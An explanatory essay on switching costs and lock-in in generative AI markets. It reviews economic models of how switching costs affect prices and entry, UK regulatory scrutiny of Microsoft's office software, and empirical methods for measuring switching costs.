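# Switching costs and lock-in in generative AI markets: how they are measured and how they shape competition

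## What are switching costs, and where do they arise in generative AI?

A switching cost is everything a customer gives up by changing supplier, beyond the difference in price and quality between the two products. Some of it is money, but usually more of it is time, stored data, acquired skill or habit. Economists developed the idea by studying markets such as bank accounts, airline loyalty schemes and office software. Competition authorities now apply it to generative AI, systems that produce text, code and images on request. They worry that a market with several good products can still not be very competitive if customers find it too hard to leave the one they have.

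*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to investments that a customer has made in dealing with one seller and would have to repeat with another. Bank accounts are a standard example, also used in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005). Suppose a rival bank would pay a customer £60 a year more in interest, but moving her salary, bills and card would take a day that she values at £100. If she looks one year ahead, she stays. She is locked in, meaning that her switching cost exceeds the gain from moving to a better or cheaper rival. If she looks two years ahead, the gain is £120 and she switches. Lock-in can therefore end through a change in either the switching cost or the gain. A rival that paid £150 a year more would end it even over one year, with the switching cost unchanged.

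ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is an assistant, a finished product through which people use an AI model. If someone has used it every day for two years, her account holds her past conversations, her standing instructions and any notes the product keeps about her work. According to *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a study for the think tank cep, people cannot transfer this kind of data to another provider. So if she moves to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, she starts with an empty history and has to explain her projects and preferences again. Whether this keeps her on ChatGPT depends on how much better Claude would be for her, and it might be a lot better.

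### The kinds of switching cost

Most customers face a mixture of the following.

| Kind | What the customer gives up | An instance in generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Skill with the old product | Knowing which instructions work well with one model, and which of its mistakes to watch for |
| Data and set-up | Stored material and connections that she must rebuild | A conversation history in ChatGPT, or a company's software tuned around one model |
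| Contract | Discounts, prepaid fees, the rest of the term | A three-year software agreement with a lower price for buying more products |
| Compatibility with other people | Easy work with those who stay behind | Colleagues who share files and meeting notes through the same suite and its AI features |
| Habit and attachment | The comfort of the familiar | Opening the same assistant each morning without considering another |

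Farrell and Klemperer note that a customer incurs learning costs only once. A developer who has learned to work with both Claude and Google's Gemini can switch between them without learning either again. Transactional costs recur with each switch, so a company that moves its mail archive from Microsoft to Google and then regrets it has to pay for a second migration. In a population that likes to try new tools, only the learning costs should therefore decline over time.

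A contractual switching cost, such as a forfeited loyalty discount, moves money from the customer to the seller and leaves society as a whole no poorer, whereas time spent retraining is lost. The customer has no reason to care about this difference, but a regulator might, because a seller can create a contractual cost just by rewriting its price list.

### What a switching cost is not

A programmer who keeps paying for Claude because it fixes more of her bugs than anything else does is not locked in, because she would leave for something better. But her purchases look the same as those of a customer who stays because leaving is a nuisance, since both bought the same thing last year and this year. Economists use the term "state dependence" for the effect of a past choice itself on the next choice, as distinct from the effect of a lasting taste for the product. Most of the work in measuring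 switching costs is separating these two effects. The distinction is not perfectly clear even in principle. Farrell and Klemperer cite psychological research from the 1950s in which people came to like a product more because they had already chosen it.

Network effects are gains that a user gets from other people's adoption. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, and a popular operating system attracts more programs. In Farrell and Klemperer's distinction, switching costs arise when a buyer wants her own purchases to be compatible with one another, while network effects arise when she wants compatibility with other users. One test is to imagine everybody switching together. If a whole office moved to Google's software at once, colleagues could still share files, so that part of the cost would vanish, but the costs of retraining and migration would remain. Compatibility with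 other people therefore doesn't fit neatly in the table above. It is a real cost of leaving for one employee, or for one firm among its clients, but a network effect produces it.

Search costs are the effort of finding out what else exists and how good it is. They affect even a first purchase, when there is nothing to switch from. Separating them from switching costs in data is possible but difficult. In one study of television viewing that Farrell and Klemperer describe, 72% of viewers acted as if they faced a cost of changing channel, and 28% as if they faced a cost of finding out what was on elsewhere.

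OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied its records and found that closed models, whose developers do not release them for download, took 80% of monthly usage at about six times the average price of open ones, with only a modest advantage in performance. They estimate that users passed up $24.8 billion in savings in 2025. Küsters and Kullas, who report the study, suggest switching costs, brand loyalty or poor information as partial causes. Each would call for a different remedy, so the distinctions between them matter. Moving between models within OpenRouter takes very little set-up because the account already exists, which makes it likelier that taste, ignorance or the labour of re-testing explains much of the pattern. OpenRouter also carries only about 1% of worldwide model use, so its customers may not be representative.

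### Three places to buy

Individuals choose consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for themselves, and either use a free version or pay for a subscription, typically monthly. Many people use several assistants at once, which economists call multi-homing (using only one is single-homing), and this makes market shares hard to interpret. If half of ChatGPT's users also use Gemini, shares of users add up to more than 100%, and shares of time spent can change without any customer leaving. Küsters and Kullas cite web-traffic figures in which Gemini had become more popular than ChatGPT for chatting by about the end of 2025. Those figures measure activity, so they give little indication of who has given up which product.

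Software developers buy models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program call a model or read data. An engineering team chooses the model, the employer pays, and the bill usually depends on how many tokens, or word fragments, the model reads and writes. Unless the company has signed a volume deal, it owes nothing beyond the calls it has already made. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Data on market shares are scarce, according to the OECD. One much-quoted set for code generation gave Claude 42% and OpenAI 21%, but it dates from mid-2025 and comes from the venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Claude's developer, Anthropic.

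Companies also get AI inside a productivity suite, a package of office software. Microsoft 365 includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, with Copilot as its AI assistant, and Google Workspace includes Gmail, Docs and Drive, with Gemini. An IT or purchasing department chooses the suite and the organisation pays for it, not the employees who use it. The commitment is also much longer. Microsoft's Enterprise Agreement, a volume contract for medium and large organisations, runs for three years.

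There are also far fewer sellers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026. According to its *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, between 20 and 30 million people in UK organisations used Microsoft's productivity software in the 2025 financial year. *Getting down to business*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that several Microsoft products had shares above 70% over a number of years, according to the CMA's initial evidence. Microsoft answered that Google Workspace competes vigorously with Microsoft 365 and that many organisations mix suppliers. The CMA accepts that Workspace is the next-closest rival but considers it a somewhat different product, partly because it runs only in a browser and has fewer security functions.

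### Seats, bundles, ties and integration

Sellers price a suite by the seat, which is one user's paid licence within an organisation's contract. A law firm with 400 staff on Microsoft 365 has 400 seats. If it buys the paid Copilot add-on for 60 of them, its seat conversion rate, the share of existing seats that also have the add-on, is 15%. The retention rate is the share of a provider's customers that are still its customers after a set period, usually a year. Neither rate is a switching cost. A firm may keep all 400 seats for years because it is satisfied, or because its contract has not run out.

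Bundling means selling products together, often at a discount. Microsoft 365 is a bundle, and some of its licences include Copilot Chat at no extra charge, as an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) pointed out to the CMA. For the law firm to choose a rival assistant, it then has to be worth at least its full price more to the firm than Copilot Chat. If the firm drops one product from a discounted bundle and the price of the others rises, that increase is a contractual switching cost.

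Tying is stricter, in that the seller makes one product available only with another. The Copilot that drafts inside Word is useful only to someone who has Word, and the Gemini that sorts mail in Gmail needs Gmail. This may simply be because the features are built into those products. The ties that concern authorities usually run the other way, with customers who need the suite having to take an extra product. This was the European Commission's objection to Microsoft's tying of Teams, its chat and meeting program.

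Integration is a technical connection that lets one product use another's data, interface and permissions. An office assistant relies on work context, meaning the emails, files, meetings, calendars and permissions that make its answers useful. Copilot gets these from Microsoft 365 and Gemini gets them from Workspace. If a law firm's lawyers prefer Claude, they can open it in a browser, but unless it can read the firm's mail and files, somebody has to find and paste in the right documents every time. Claude could therefore be the worse product for that firm even if it is the better model. The CMA makes the same point about security software, where a company that wants a rival's product may have to retrain staff, rework its security procedures and build connections to Microsoft's applications.

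The firm can avoid the cost of switching suites by multi-homing, which here means keeping Microsoft 365 and paying for Claude as well. Whether rivals can survive on such customers depends partly on what the suite's owner does. If it withholds access to the work context, or prices the bundle so that hardly anyone buys a second assistant, rivals may lose the customers or inputs they need to compete effectively. Economists and lawyers call this foreclosure.

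### Cheap to leave, or expensive?

The evidence from these markets seems to conflict. Among models, the OECD tracks a frontier of the best performance available at each price. Eight developers now reach it, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a place on it lasts only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas expected a winner-takes-most market, but they now see real competition among several firms. Many observers conclude that switching costs between models are low.

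That inference is incomplete because the frontier shows which models are best for their price, not whether customers moved to them. Products could overtake one another every few months while most buyers kept the one they had. Küsters and Kullas themselves quote a study of OpenRouter in which developers tended to stay with a model once it finally worked for their task.

The authorities have reached nearly the opposite view of office software. In October 2026, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) was to designate Microsoft as having strategic market status, which would let the regulator set rules for its conduct. The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026) reports that the regulator found a strong position in productivity software and four related areas, reinforced by barriers to switching. Microsoft disagrees and says its products,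 including Copilot, are open and interoperable. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

Both views could be right, because they concern different purchases. Microsoft could replace the model underneath Copilot, and the law firm would still have the same seats, contract and files. Competition among model developers would have worked, with Microsoft as the customer who switched, but the firm would find it no easier to leave Microsoft. It remains unclear how much the difficulty of leaving a suite also keeps customers using the assistant sold inside it, when they can open a rival assistant in another browser tab.

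## Do switching costs raise prices and keep rivals out?

Economists usually judge the effect of switching costs by comparing a market that has them with one that does not. The simplest benchmark is Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products compete only on price. Suppose two companies offer the same AI assistant, and each spends £10 a year on computing for every user. If one charges £12, the other can take all its customers by charging £11.99, and they keep undercutting each other until both charge £10. At that price, which equals marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer), neither company makes a profit.

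Now suppose the market lasts two years, and switching assistants in the second year takes a user £6 worth of effort. The companies can charge new and existing customers different prices, but they cannot commit to next year's price. This is the core model in Farrell and Klemperer's chapter, and the solution starts with the second year.

A user who chose company A would have to give up £6 to move to company B. B loses money if it charges less than £10, so in the second year A can charge her just under £16 and keep her. Each customer is therefore worth £6 in second-year profit, and both companies compete for that profit in the first year. If A charges £10 in the first year, B can charge £9 and still make a profit over the two years. Competition pushes the first-year price down to £4, where the £6 loss equals the later profit.

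| | No switching cost | Switching cost of £6 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year price | £10 | £4 |
| Second-year price | £10 | £16 |
| Total paid | £20 | £20 |

The £16 price in the second year only recovers the earlier discount. Farrell and Klemperer point out that the £4 price is not predatory, although it is below cost. This holds even if users do not foresee the £16 price. Both companies will charge it, so short-sighted and far-sighted users have the same reason to choose either company.

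Suppose instead that B improves its assistant, so that in the second year it is worth £5 more to every user than A's. A's customers still stay, because switching would take £6 of effort for £5 of extra value. If B charges £10, A can keep them by cutting its price to about £11. To win them from A at £10, B would have to charge less than £9, which is below its cost. Newcomers have no switching cost, so they choose B, which can charge them nearly £15. A's old customers never get the better product, but they do benefit from B's improvement, because they pay £5 less than they would have.

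Whether this is a waste depends on where the £6 comes from. If it reflects unavoidable effort, switching is not worth it for a £5 gain that lasts a single year. If B's lead lasted two years, the gain would be £10 and A would lose its customers. But if A created the £6 itself, say with a cancellation penalty, keeping customers on the worse assistant wastes £5 each.

The total of £20 also depends on the companies being able to give the customer the whole £6 in advance. A light user might cost only £2 a year to serve, and the same reasoning would then give a first-year price of minus £4. But a company that paid people to open accounts would attract many who only wanted the £4. If the price can't go below zero, the light user pays nothing in the first year and £8 in the second, for a service that costs £4 to provide over the two years. Farrell and Klemperer also note that sellers may spend their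 future profits on marketing instead of discounts, in which case customers lose and the sellers are no better off.

### Investing and harvesting

Companies that negotiate each contract can charge old and new customers differently, but many consumer subscriptions have one public price. As Klemperer describes in *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs*, a firm with a single price must choose between a low price that captures market share, which economists call investing, and a high price that exploits existing customers, which they call harvesting.

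Farrell and Klemperer write the trade-off as an equation:

value of the firm now = this period's profit + δ × value of the firm next period

Here δ, the discount factor, is what £1 next period is worth today, and the firm's value next period depends on how many customers it has by then. A higher price raises current profit but leaves fewer customers to profit from later, so anything that lowers δ pushes prices up. Farrell and Klemperer cite Chevalier and Scharfstein's study of American supermarkets, which found that the chains shortest of cash raised their prices relative to other chains in recessions. An AI company that depends on investors' money might do the same if that money ran short.

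For a long time most economists thought harvesting would win. Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, studied two sellers over an unlimited number of periods, with new customers arriving and some old ones leaving in each. They found that prices and profits were higher than in a market without switching costs. In their model each seller follows a simple rule:

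price = own cost + α + β × own market share last period + γ × (rival's cost − own cost)

The constants α, β and γ are all positive. For example, if α were £2, β were £4 and both firms had costs of £10, a seller with 70% of the market would charge £14.80 and a seller with 30% would charge £13.20. The bigger firm has more existing customers to profit from, so it charges more, wins fewer of the newcomers and shrinks. Market shares settle quickly. The long-run price is lower when sellers are more patient, when the market grows faster and when customers leave the market sooner. It is higher when the products differ more.

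Customers' expectations can also raise prices. A buyer who knows she will probably stay for years cares little about a discount she expects to disappear, and even less if she thinks a company that wins many customers this year will have more of them locked in to profit from next year. Discounts therefore win fewer customers, so sellers offer smaller ones. But if a buyer expects a low price to last longer than her current preference between the products, switching costs make her more responsive to price and can lower prices. Farrell and Klemperer thought this case less likely and cautiously concluded that switching costs usually raise prices.

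Evidence from the US market for toll-free 800 numbers supports the view that switching costs raise prices. Businesses lost their numbers if they changed telephone company, until a reform let them keep them. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices in response, and cut them most on larger contracts. The market was growing rapidly, which should have encouraged the companies to keep prices low to win new customers, but before the reform the incentive to charge locked-in customers more had still been stronger.

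### The case that switching costs lower prices

Beggs and Klemperer assumed that a customer who has bought once never switches. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) dropped that assumption in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* In their simplest model, two sellers with somewhat different products compete repeatedly for one customer, who tends to stay with the seller she last bought from but sometimes switches. Each seller can base its price on which of them she last bought from. They solved the model numerically for a range of switching costs, with a production cost of 0.5 in the model's units.

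| Switching cost | Price from her current seller | Price from the rival | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0.00 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0.00 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 0.00 | 2.18 |

As loyalty increases, the average price falls at first because the rival cuts its price to win a customer who will be valuable once it has her. This keeps her current seller from raising its own price much. When Dubé and colleagues replaced these sellers with ones that ignored the future, prices rose at every step. The model doesn't allow prices below zero, and in all the runs they tabulate for it, the average price stops falling at about the point where the rival's price reaches zero. Beyond that, the rival can't cut its price further, so additional loyalty mostly helps the current seller.

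They then asked where real products lie on this curve, using data on purchases of refrigerated orange juice and tub margarine by several hundred households in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. Temporary discounts helped them separate state dependence from taste. If a household that usually buys Tropicana tries Minute Maid on sale and keeps buying it after the sale ends, the purchase itself has probably changed the household's behaviour. The average switching cost was 19% of the price for orange juice and 13% for margarine. For the most loyal 5% of households, it was about 60% or more.

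When these estimates were used in a fuller version of the model, the price of Minute Maid fell from $1.51 to $1.49 and that of Tropicana from $1.79 to $1.77. Loyalty had to be four times as strong as estimated before both brands became more expensive than they would have been without it. When Dubé and colleagues instead treated loyalty as a penalty for leaving a brand rather than a bonus for staying, prices fell by 1% to 7% at the estimated switching costs, and orange juice stayed cheaper even at four times those costs. In the version published in 2009, also titled *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, the largest fall is 18%, and prices do not rise even when the switching cost is about as large as the product's price.

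These prices are simulated, and at realistic switching costs they fall so little that few shoppers would notice. The more important result is that prices didn't rise, although the older theory had led economists to expect they would.

The result also holds beyond groceries and a single computer model. Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, proved for a broad class of markets that small switching costs lower the average price and large ones raise it. A small switching cost lets the current seller charge a little more and forces its rival to charge about the same amount less. Because the two make nearly equal numbers of sales, these changes cancel out in the average price. Both sellers also cut their prices because they value having the customer next time, so the average price falls. The changes don't cancel out if one seller makes most of the sales, for instance because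 its product is better. Cabral concludes that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive markets less competitive.

Rhodes (2013), in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, finds that the effect of switching costs on prices can change over time. In a model with young and old customers, switching costs lower long-run prices unless customers are much more patient than firms. But if one firm starts with a much larger market share, average prices can be higher at first, because many people buy from that firm while it keeps its price high to profit from locked-in customers. Old customers lose in either case, while young ones often gain. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, reach a similar conclusion and argue that regulators should worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets.

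Viard's telephone evidence can be consistent with this. If changing an 800 number was very costly for a business that had advertised it for years, the market may have started on the rising part of the curve, where lower switching costs mean lower prices.

### Can a rival still get in?

Switching costs can attract entrants when an established firm charges everyone the same price and keeps it high to profit from its existing customers. An entrant can then undercut it and win new customers, even if the entrant is somewhat less efficient. The working paper behind Beggs and Klemperer's article *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs* therefore concludes that switching costs make a market more attractive to enter. Farrell and Klemperer agree about small entrants but expect large-scale entry to be too hard. An entrant that needs many customers to cover its fixed costs has to win some from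 existing suppliers, and those who switch most readily are likely to leave it just as readily.

Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed that even a small customer base can deter entry, because a firm with few locked-in customers to profit from will respond aggressively to a newcomer. A firm that fears entry may therefore set a higher price than it otherwise would, or a lower one to lock in customers before the entrant arrives.

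The OECD's rising count of AI model developers shows that new ones have been able to enter. But the theory predicts entry in a market with plenty of uncommitted customers, and the count doesn't measure how many of the new developers could win customers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Which assumptions fit AI?

Generative AI is still gaining first-time users and first-time corporate buyers, which favours investing over harvesting. Growth will eventually slow, and a price that suits a market of mostly new customers may not suit one of mostly existing customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) applies this two-stage reasoning to a developer that supplies a model to another business before any rival exists. In its analysis, a low licence fee encourages the business to adapt the model and learn to use it, which makes a later rival less attractive even without an exit fee. Making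 the model more open also encourages adaptation, but it lowers the cost of adapting the rival's model too.

The effect of rapid quality change is harder to judge. In the example above, a £5 advantage was too small to make anyone switch. A year's improvement in AI models can be worth much more than that, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a large enough gap in price and performance can overcome even the cost of rebuilding coding tools around another model. But models stay on the OECD's frontier for only a few months, so a developer who expects their current supplier to catch up soon may sensibly wait rather than switch twice.

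Short-lived leads also affect prices. Quality-adjusted prices have fallen steeply, so a developer can reasonably expect today's low price to last longer than today's ranking of models. This is the exception Farrell and Klemperer allowed, in which switching costs lower prices by making buyers more responsive to them. It may fit the market for models better than it fits banking. However, low prices would not prove that customers can leave easily. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that switching friction can grow even as token prices fall, because it comes from stored memory and interfaces rather than from the model.

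Cheap subscriptions look like the £4 price in the example. A free plan is below cost unless something else, such as advertising, pays for it, and a flat monthly fee can be below cost for a heavy user and above it for a light one. Pricing below cost could be an investment in locked-in customers, but a seller might also offer a free plan only to advertise the paid one. Sellers can also harvest locked-in customers without raising the price. If serving a user costs £16 this year and £4 next year, and the switching cost is still £6, the model gives a price of £10 in both years, which is £6 below cost this year and £6 above it next year.

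A seller could also profit from locked-in customers by lowering quality, with tighter usage limits or more advertising. In theory, competition restrains this. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models AI services that answer questions. In the model, heavy advertising works best when rivals are weak, and stronger rivals push the service towards subscriptions and ad-free answers.

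Customers' foresight about later prices matters less when all sellers are alike, as in the two-year example, and more when one seller will be better placed to profit from locked-in customers. Someone choosing a £20 assistant has little idea what it will cost in three years, and she may not think about it because she can cancel monthly. A large company can negotiate a price cap, but it will find it harder to write a contract that stops the product from getting worse. Farrell and Klemperer warn that fixing the price alone does not easily solve the problem.

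The assumption that an entrant starts with no customers fits generative AI markets worst. When Microsoft entered the market for assistants, millions of people already used its office software, and Google had Gmail and Docs. Neither had to persuade these customers to change supplier, so the switching costs that hinder other entrants helped them. They can also give the assistant away and earn the money back on the suite, which single-product economic models don't capture. Tying the two products together would strengthen their advantage.

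Office suites themselves, with high switching costs and very unequal sellers, come closest to the conditions under which nearly all of these models predict higher prices. The fit is still imperfect, because the dominant firm in Beggs and Klemperer's model and in Fabra and Garcia's charges more and gradually loses share to its smaller rival, while Microsoft has kept its very large shares for years. Farrell and Klemperer allow for lasting dominance when larger firms have lower costs or when customers benefit from using the same product as everyone else, and both are plausible for software that whole offices share.

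## How can a switching cost be measured?

Small switching costs tend to lower prices and large ones to raise them, so a regulator worried about AI assistants needs to know how large the costs are. Carlsson and Löfgren (2006) explain in *Airline choice, switching costs and frequent flyer programmes* that this is hard to find out because most customers never switch and so never bear the cost. Sellers do have records of customers staying, which many people take as evidence of lock-in.

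Two hypothetical markets each have two equally priced assistants, A and B, which split the customers equally. In both markets, 80% of customers choose the same assistant this month as last month. In the first, the taste market, half the customers favour A and choose it with probability 0.887 every month, whatever they chose before. The other half favour B in the same way. Each customer's chance of making the same choice two months in a row is 0.887² + 0.113², or about 80%. In the second, the memory market, nobody has a favourite, and everyone repeats last month's choice with probability 0.8.

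| Last two choices | Chance of choosing A next, taste market | Chance of choosing A next, memory market |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B, then B | 0.125 | 0.2 |

In the taste market, a customer who chose A and then B has chosen each once, so her record is no evidence of which she prefers, and she is equally likely to choose either next. In the memory market, she has the same 20% chance of leaving B next month as any other B user. Market shares and repeat rates are identical in the two markets, but a promotion would affect them differently. If B gave away a free month and everybody took it, B's share the month after would be 50% in the taste market and 80% in the memory market.

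### The standard choice model

Economists usually put both explanations into one equation, which gives the value, or utility, that a customer gets from each product each time she chooses:

utility = her taste for the product − β × price + γ × (1 if she chose it last time, 0 if not) + chance

Taste covers every lasting reason to like the product, including its quality. β is the weight she gives to a dollar of price, γ is the extra utility of the product she chose last time, and the chance term covers passing influences such as a colleague's recommendation. She chooses the product with the highest total utility. Under the usual assumption about the chance term, this is a logit model, and the probability of choosing each product is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility excluding the chance term.

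If a customer likes two products equally and they cost the same, the probability that she stays with her current one is e^γ / (e^γ + 1). A stay rate of 0.8 makes staying four times as likely as leaving, so e^γ = 4 and γ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing γ by β, her price sensitivity, converts it to money. If β is 0.1 per dollar, the bonus for staying is worth about $14. If her current subscription costs $20, the rival would have to charge about $6 to make her equally likely to stay or leave.

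The $14 estimate is correct for the memory market. But an analyst who left taste out of the equation would get the same estimate for the taste market, where the true switching cost is zero.

The figure's accuracy also depends on β. If β were 0.2, the same stay rate would give $7. Habit makes β hard to estimate, because customers who stay after a price rise out of habit may look as if they don't care about price. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) warns that models without state dependence conflate habit with price insensitivity, and that regulators may then underestimate how far firms can exploit habit.

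The equation also assumes that the customer thinks only about the current month. Suppose a rival is $5 a month cheaper and she expects to use an assistant for another year. If she stays, she pays $60 more over the year, so her switching cost is probably above $60, but the one-month model requires it only to be above $5. Shcherbakov (2016), in *Measuring consumer switching costs in the television industry*, therefore modelled customers who look ahead. The estimated switching costs for American pay television between 1992 and 2006 were $159 to $242 for cable and $212 to $276 for satellite, in 1997 dollars.

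### Separating taste from memory

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished true state dependence, in which past choices themselves affect later ones, from spurious state dependence, in which lasting differences between people produce the same pattern. He illustrated the difference with urns of red and black balls. If each person has an urn with a different mixture and puts every ball back, past draws predict future ones only because they reveal the mixture. If drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, each red draw makes later red draws more likely.

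Separating switching costs from lasting tastes takes panel data (repeated records of the same people) and an equation that lets taste differ from person to person. Using one average taste for everybody overstates the bonus a product gets from having been chosen before, since the people who chose it earlier tend to be those who like it. Heckman found this in data on the employment of married women. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before did raise the chance of working now, but methods that controlled poorly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect.

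One check is to shuffle each customer's choices into random order and fit the model again. Shuffling preserves her tastes but removes the original sequence, so any bonus the model still finds for repeating the previous choice must reflect taste. The check fails if her needs change over time, a possibility Heckman's analysis also allowed for. For example, a consultant might use Claude throughout a six-month coding project and then return to ChatGPT. Her record would show the long runs that memory would produce, even though only her work changed. Temporary price cuts, which Dubé and colleagues used in studying orange juice purchases, are better evidence because they change what a customer chooses without changing what she needs.

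Past choices can affect later ones for several reasons, so showing the effect doesn't identify its cause. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, compared three explanations: loyalty, where customers value a product more for having bought it; search, where they don't look at the alternatives; and learning, where they know the quality only of what they have tried. Their grocery data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. The difference matters for competition because each explanation gives sellers different reasons to raise or cut prices. The finding may not hold for AI assistants, because learning seems much more plausible for a product whose quality takes weeks to judge.

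Records also tend to start after people have already chosen a product. If a panel begins in January and someone is already using ChatGPT, she may be using it because she prefers it. A model that assumes her January product was random will attribute too much of her later use to habit. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, show that simple ways of handling this can misestimate the bonus a product gets from having been chosen before by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long panels. They instead estimate the unobserved starting point along with the rest of the model. AI providers have less of this problem with their own customers, since their records can go back to the day each person signed up.

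*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) presents a newer method that does not assume how tastes vary across the population. It gives each household its own unrestricted taste for each product and estimates the bonus from equations in which those tastes cancel out. The paper applies the method to 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 households in 2019, or about six per household. Someone who reconsiders a subscription every month would make six choices in half a year, so similar data on assistants would not need to cover many years.

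Even with perfect records, economists must settle part of the switching cost by assumption. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) explains that this is because choices reveal only differences in utility. Suppose 90% of A's users stay each month but only 60% of B's do, and β is 0.1. People might prefer A by about $9 and face a switching cost of $13 in either direction. Or they might prefer B by about $4, with a cost of $26 to leave A and none to leave B. Both explanations produce the same stay rates.

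### New customers, defaults and forced choices

New customers' choices can help distinguish a preference for A from a cost of leaving it, because new customers have no previous provider to leave. Assuming they have the same tastes as everyone else, 71% of them would choose A if customers prefer it, compared with 40% if A is only harder to leave.

Benjamin Handel's 2013 study of health insurance at a large employer worked this way. Existing staff stayed on last year's plan by default, while new staff had no default. When the premium for comprehensive cover rose, Handel compared about 1,500 people who joined that year with about 1,500 who had joined the year before. The two groups were almost identical demographically. The newest staff were much less likely to choose comprehensive cover at its new price, but many who had joined a year earlier still had it. In LSE's *Nudging people with better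 information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel estimates that inertia cost employees $2,032 a year on average, after allowing for their health and dislike of risk. An hour of paperwork can't plausibly cost that much, so some of them were probably not thinking about the choice.

Handel also found that easier switching could make such a market worse, because as people move to the plans that suit them, the sick concentrate in comprehensive cover and its premium rises. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* reached a different overall result for California's insurance exchange, which four firms dominate. It put the cost of inertia at 44% of the average premium. Removing inertia in the model worsened the sorting of sick and healthy people between plans, but average premiums still fell by 13.2% because the firms lost market power.

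A seller sometimes creates the experiment by making its product the default for some customers and not others. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, in Network Law Review, describes evidence from the US government's 1990s case against Microsoft. Internet Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that made it the default browser, and from 20% to 30% at others. If the two sets of providers had similar customers, the default raised Explorer's share by about 60 percentage points. We can't tell from this figure whether people kept Explorer because switching was a nuisance, because they never thought about it, or because they came to like it.

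In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the reasons people stay with a search engine. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, nearly all of whom used Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% moved to Bing. The effort of switching therefore did not explain why most people stayed on Google.

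Other users received $10 to make Bing their default for two days and then heard nothing more. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Among those who kept it, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. Another group used Bing for two weeks, most of them for $10, and then had to choose a search engine again. A third of the Google users who had taken the $10 chose Bing, far more than among those who had to choose without trying it first.

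Allcott and colleagues estimate from these differences that the cost of switching is negligible, that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, and that mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality explain much of the rest. Inattention isn't strictly a switching cost, because someone who never considers switching isn't deterred by a cost. But a choice model fitted to the same people's search records would include inattention in γ. The distinction between inattention and mistaken beliefs matters for remedies, because a menu of options helps inattentive users but does little for people who wrongly believe the alternative is bad.

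The experiment is probably the best template for studying assistants, but its estimates may not apply to them. Bing works almost as well on the first day as it does later, while an assistant that holds two years of someone's projects is harder to replace. Participants also came from a paid survey panel, and a $10 payment would not lead an employer to change suppliers.

### Prices and market shares alone

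Outsiders can find prices and market shares more easily than data on customers' individual choices. Shy (2002), in *A quick-and-easy method for estimating switching costs*, showed how to calculate a switching cost from prices and market shares alone, and applied the method to Israeli mobile phones and Finnish bank deposits.

Suppose sellers A and B charge p_A and p_B and have N_A and N_B customers. Shy assumes that A charges as much as it can without tempting B to undercut it and take all its customers. To win them, B would have to charge p_A minus their switching cost, S_A. It would then sell to everybody, at a lower price than before. A's price is at its limit when B would earn the same either way:

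p_B × N_B = (p_A − S_A) × (N_A + N_B)

Rearranging gives the switching cost of A's customers:

S_A = p_A − p_B × N_B / (N_A + N_B)

If both sellers charge $20 and have equal shares, S_A is 20 − 20 × ½, or $10. The formula doesn't depend on whether anybody switches, so the result is the same in the taste market, in the memory market, and in a market where customers move back and forth every day.

The formula has other problems that are worse for AI than for phones:

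- **Free products.** If A and B are both free, S_A is zero, however much history their users have stored.
- **The cost of serving customers.** Shy's version leaves it out, but running an AI model is expensive. If each subscriber costs $10 to serve, the same reasoning gives a switching cost of $5 instead of $10. If sellers charge less than the service costs them, as some AI companies may, the reasoning breaks down, since taking more customers would only add to the loss.
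- **Size.** If A has 80% of the market and B has 20%, both at $20, the formula gives $16 for A's customers and $4 for B's. A seller that grew large by being better will appear to have locked its customers in.

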